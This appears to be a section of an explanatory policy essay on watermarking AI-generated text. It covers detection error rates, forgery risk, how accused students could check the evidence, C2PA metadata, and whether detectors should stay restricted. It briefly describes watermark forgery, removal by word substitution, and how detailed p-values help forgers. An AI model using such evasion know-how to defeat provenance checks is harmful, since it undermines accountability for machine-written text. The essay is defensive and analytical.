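Google has released SynthID-Text as open source, and developers can use it through a popular software library to mark and check text from their own models with their own keys. The code alone doesn't let anyone check text from Google's Gemini, because that requires Google's key. According to industry coverage cited in a United Nations University commentary, Google uses SynthID across text, photos, audio and video.

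Open code makes research easier. Zhang and colleagues used an open-source version of the watermark for their stealing attack, and the attack rarely produced a forgery that passed. That result is mildly reassuring for Anthropic too, although its version may use different settings and a better attack may appear.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 carry the watermark. With OpenAI's 92% detection rate for unedited passages of 400 tokens, the detector flags 460 of the marked essays. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 unmarked ones. About one in six of the 555 flags is therefore wrong.

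If π is the share of texts that carry the mark, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged text really carries the mark is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Here π is 0.05, which gives 83%. The table shows what happens if every writer who used the model replaced some of its words with synonyms.

| Words replaced | Marked essays flagged | Unmarked essays flagged | Flags that are wrong | Unflagged essays that are marked |
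|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 95 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 330 | 95 | 22% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 85 | 95 | 53% | 4.2% |

In the last row, more than half of the flags are wrong. An unflagged essay has a 4.2% chance of being watermarked, compared with 5% for an essay picked at random, so the university learns almost nothing from a clean result. Most students who edit heavily avoid being flagged, while the number of false flags stays the same.

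A flagged text is more likely to carry the mark if there was already good reason to suspect it. With these rates, a flag multiplies the odds that a text carries the mark by 0.92/0.01, or 92. For an essay picked at random, that changes the odds from 19 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favor. If a teacher had independent evidence that made the odds even, a flag would raise them to 92 to 1 in favor. A detector is much better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to screening everyone.

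Repeated screening also makes a false flag more likely for honest students. Someone who writes 40 essays during a degree without ever using a model has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. A university that ignored this might mistake a single flag in four years for strong evidence.

A flag doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A text that barely passes the threshold gets the same verdict as one with a p-value of one in a billion. Among 9,500 unmarked essays, the detector should produce about 95 p-values below 0.01 but almost certainly none below one in a billion. An accused person therefore has good reason to ask for the p-value and the number of tokens tested. But Milis and colleagues found that p-values also help forgers, so a provider might want to give them only to an examiner it trusts.

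Even a correct flag doesn't prove misconduct. Some of the 460 students in the first row may have written their essays in another language and had the model translate them, which the university might allow. An unmarked essay may also be AI-written, because text from another provider's model wouldn't be expected to match this provider's key.

### Why a low false positive rate doesn't rule out forgery

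Like soundness, the false positive rate covers only coincidental matches. It excludes forged text, which someone has deliberately made to match, and this omission can matter in a dispute.

Suppose that before testing a disputed text, an investigator thinks there is a 45% chance it is the provider's genuine output, a 5% chance someone forged it and a 50% chance it is unrelated to the provider. The detector reports a match for 92% of genuine output, 1% of unrelated text and, in this example, every forgery. After a match, the probabilities are about 88% for genuine output, 11% for forgery and 1% for unrelated text.

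After the match, coincidence is very unlikely, but forgery is more likely than it was before. If the provider cut the false positive rate to one in a million without missing more genuine texts, the chance of forgery would still be about 11%. A better threshold can't lower that chance, because genuine and forged texts both pass. Only other evidence can, such as the results of a forgery test, a record of the original output, or a reason to think that nobody had the motive or the means to forge the text.

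How much forgery matters depends on who is accused. Students normally submit their own essays, so a forger would have to tamper with an essay first. Honest translation or coincidence is a more likely cause of a wrongful accusation. Forgery is a serious possibility when people blame a provider for harmful text found online, because whoever published the text may be anonymous and may want to damage the provider.

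### What an accused person could check

Nobody can use a watermark to prove that they wrote something alone. If a detector finds no mark, the text may have come from an unmarked model or someone may have edited the mark out, as Anthropic warns. An accused person can realistically only test the evidence against them. The table compares six ways to do this.

| Method | Who can run the check | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
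|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted detector | Approved organisations | The text carries the provider's mark | The accused depends on others for access |
| Independent examiner | An expert with the key or full scores | The same, with the strength of the evidence | Cost, and another person who must protect the key |
| Published half-key | Anyone | The text carries the public half of the mark | Misses many short texts, and forgers can target it |
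| Signature in the text | Anyone | The provider signed a passage | Needs long, nearly unedited text |
| Provider's log | The provider | The original wording and perhaps the time | Privacy, and reliance on the provider's records |
| Signed file metadata | Anyone | The file is unchanged since signing | Plain text loses it when copied |

Besides repeating the test, an independent examiner with access to the provider's detector could run it on earlier essays that the student undoubtedly wrote without AI. If several of them matched, the detector might handle the student's style badly. With the key, the examiner could also generate new text from the model and check that the provider uses that key. In a long enough text, the examiner could look for the uneven pattern that Gloaguen and colleagues found in forgeries. The Code lists independent researchers as eligible users, but doesn't oblige providers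 to share their keys with them.

The two cryptographic options would reduce the need to trust the provider, but neither suits an ordinary dispute yet. If the provider published a half-key, a student could repeat the public part of the test, but the provider would keep most of the evidence against forgery. Signatures hidden in the text are still too long and too fragile for most essays. Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements offer neither option.

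A log can expose piggyback forgery, which a robust watermark can't. If a provider recorded that its model wrote "unsafe" and the disputed leaflet has "safe", the change is obvious. But the provider has to search its own records, and an outsider can't tell whether it has deleted or overlooked an entry. The provider could publish a hash of the log each day. That would make later changes detectable but wouldn't show that the log was complete when hashed.

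Logs also raise privacy problems that a watermark avoids. Bontcheva and colleagues accept logging only if the provider keeps logs for a limited time, deletes them securely and lets users control what it stores. If a dispute begins two years later, the provider may therefore have rightly deleted the text. Users can keep their own records, and for a student, dated drafts may be better evidence than any test of the final wording.

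### Signed metadata and C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed file metadata, which users see as "Content Credentials". The provider attaches a record of the file's origin and signs it, so anyone with suitable software can check whether the record is authentic. Checking a signature avoids the statistical errors described above and doesn't require a secret detector.

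As with any separate signature, copying the words leaves the record behind, so the record is of little use against a student who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay. Converting or re-saving a file, or taking a screenshot, can also remove it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, the standard works best among people and platforms that choose to preserve the metadata.

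Signed metadata works much better when someone wants to prove a document is authentic. If a drug company publishes its leaflets as signed files, a reader who finds a suspicious copy can ask for the signed version. A forger can change the advice in a copy but can't produce the company's valid signature for the altered file. Puccetti recommends metadata for sensitive material such as AI-generated medical documents, and suggests both metadata and watermarks for general-purpose writing.

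OpenAI's public tool checks images for signed metadata and a watermark. If the tool finds neither, OpenAI draws no conclusion about whether its systems made the image. OpenAI also notes in its help pages that provenance signals don't identify who created the content or why.

### Should detectors stay restricted?

The best argument for restricting detectors is that people would misuse the results. OpenAI gives its detector's limitations as one reason for starting with researchers and expert organisations. If every teacher could check an essay for a watermark, many would treat a match as proof, and few would estimate how many matches are wrong. An expert is more likely to know that results for short or translated texts need extra care.

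That argument assumes that approved users are careful. The Code gives detector access to educational institutions, which are the most likely to accuse students, and approving a university doesn't guarantee that its staff understand false positives. Providers can reduce this risk by reporting error rates with each result or by declining to test short passages. They could also do both with a public detector.

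Security is the other common argument for restricting a detector, but it is much weaker for a detector that returns only a verdict than for one that returns detailed scores. In tests by Milis and colleagues, a verdict-only detector gave attackers little help with forgery or removal. A more patient attacker might do better, so a provider has some reason to be cautious and limit queries. But restricting the detector does nothing against attackers who work out the watermarking rule from ordinary output or change one word in a genuine answer.

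Restricting access to detectors weakens accountability. If OpenAI decides which researchers can use its detector, it also influences who can measure the error rates or discover a successful forgery. The public has to rely on a few approved users to find and report problems. Readers also lose the benefit Article 50 was supposed to give them, since someone who sees suspicious text online usually can't check it.

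A provider can widen access to an online detection service at any time, but it can't recall detection software once people have downloaded it. This favours starting with an online service that returns only a verdict, rather than publishing the detector, at least until outsiders have tested how well the watermark resists forgery.

A provider could treat accused people more fairly without opening its detector to everyone. It could let anyone facing a formal accusation have the text retested by an independent examiner, who would see the full score and explain it to both sides. Few people would need this, so the extra queries would give attackers little help. A university could also refuse to act on a match until the student had been offered such a test.
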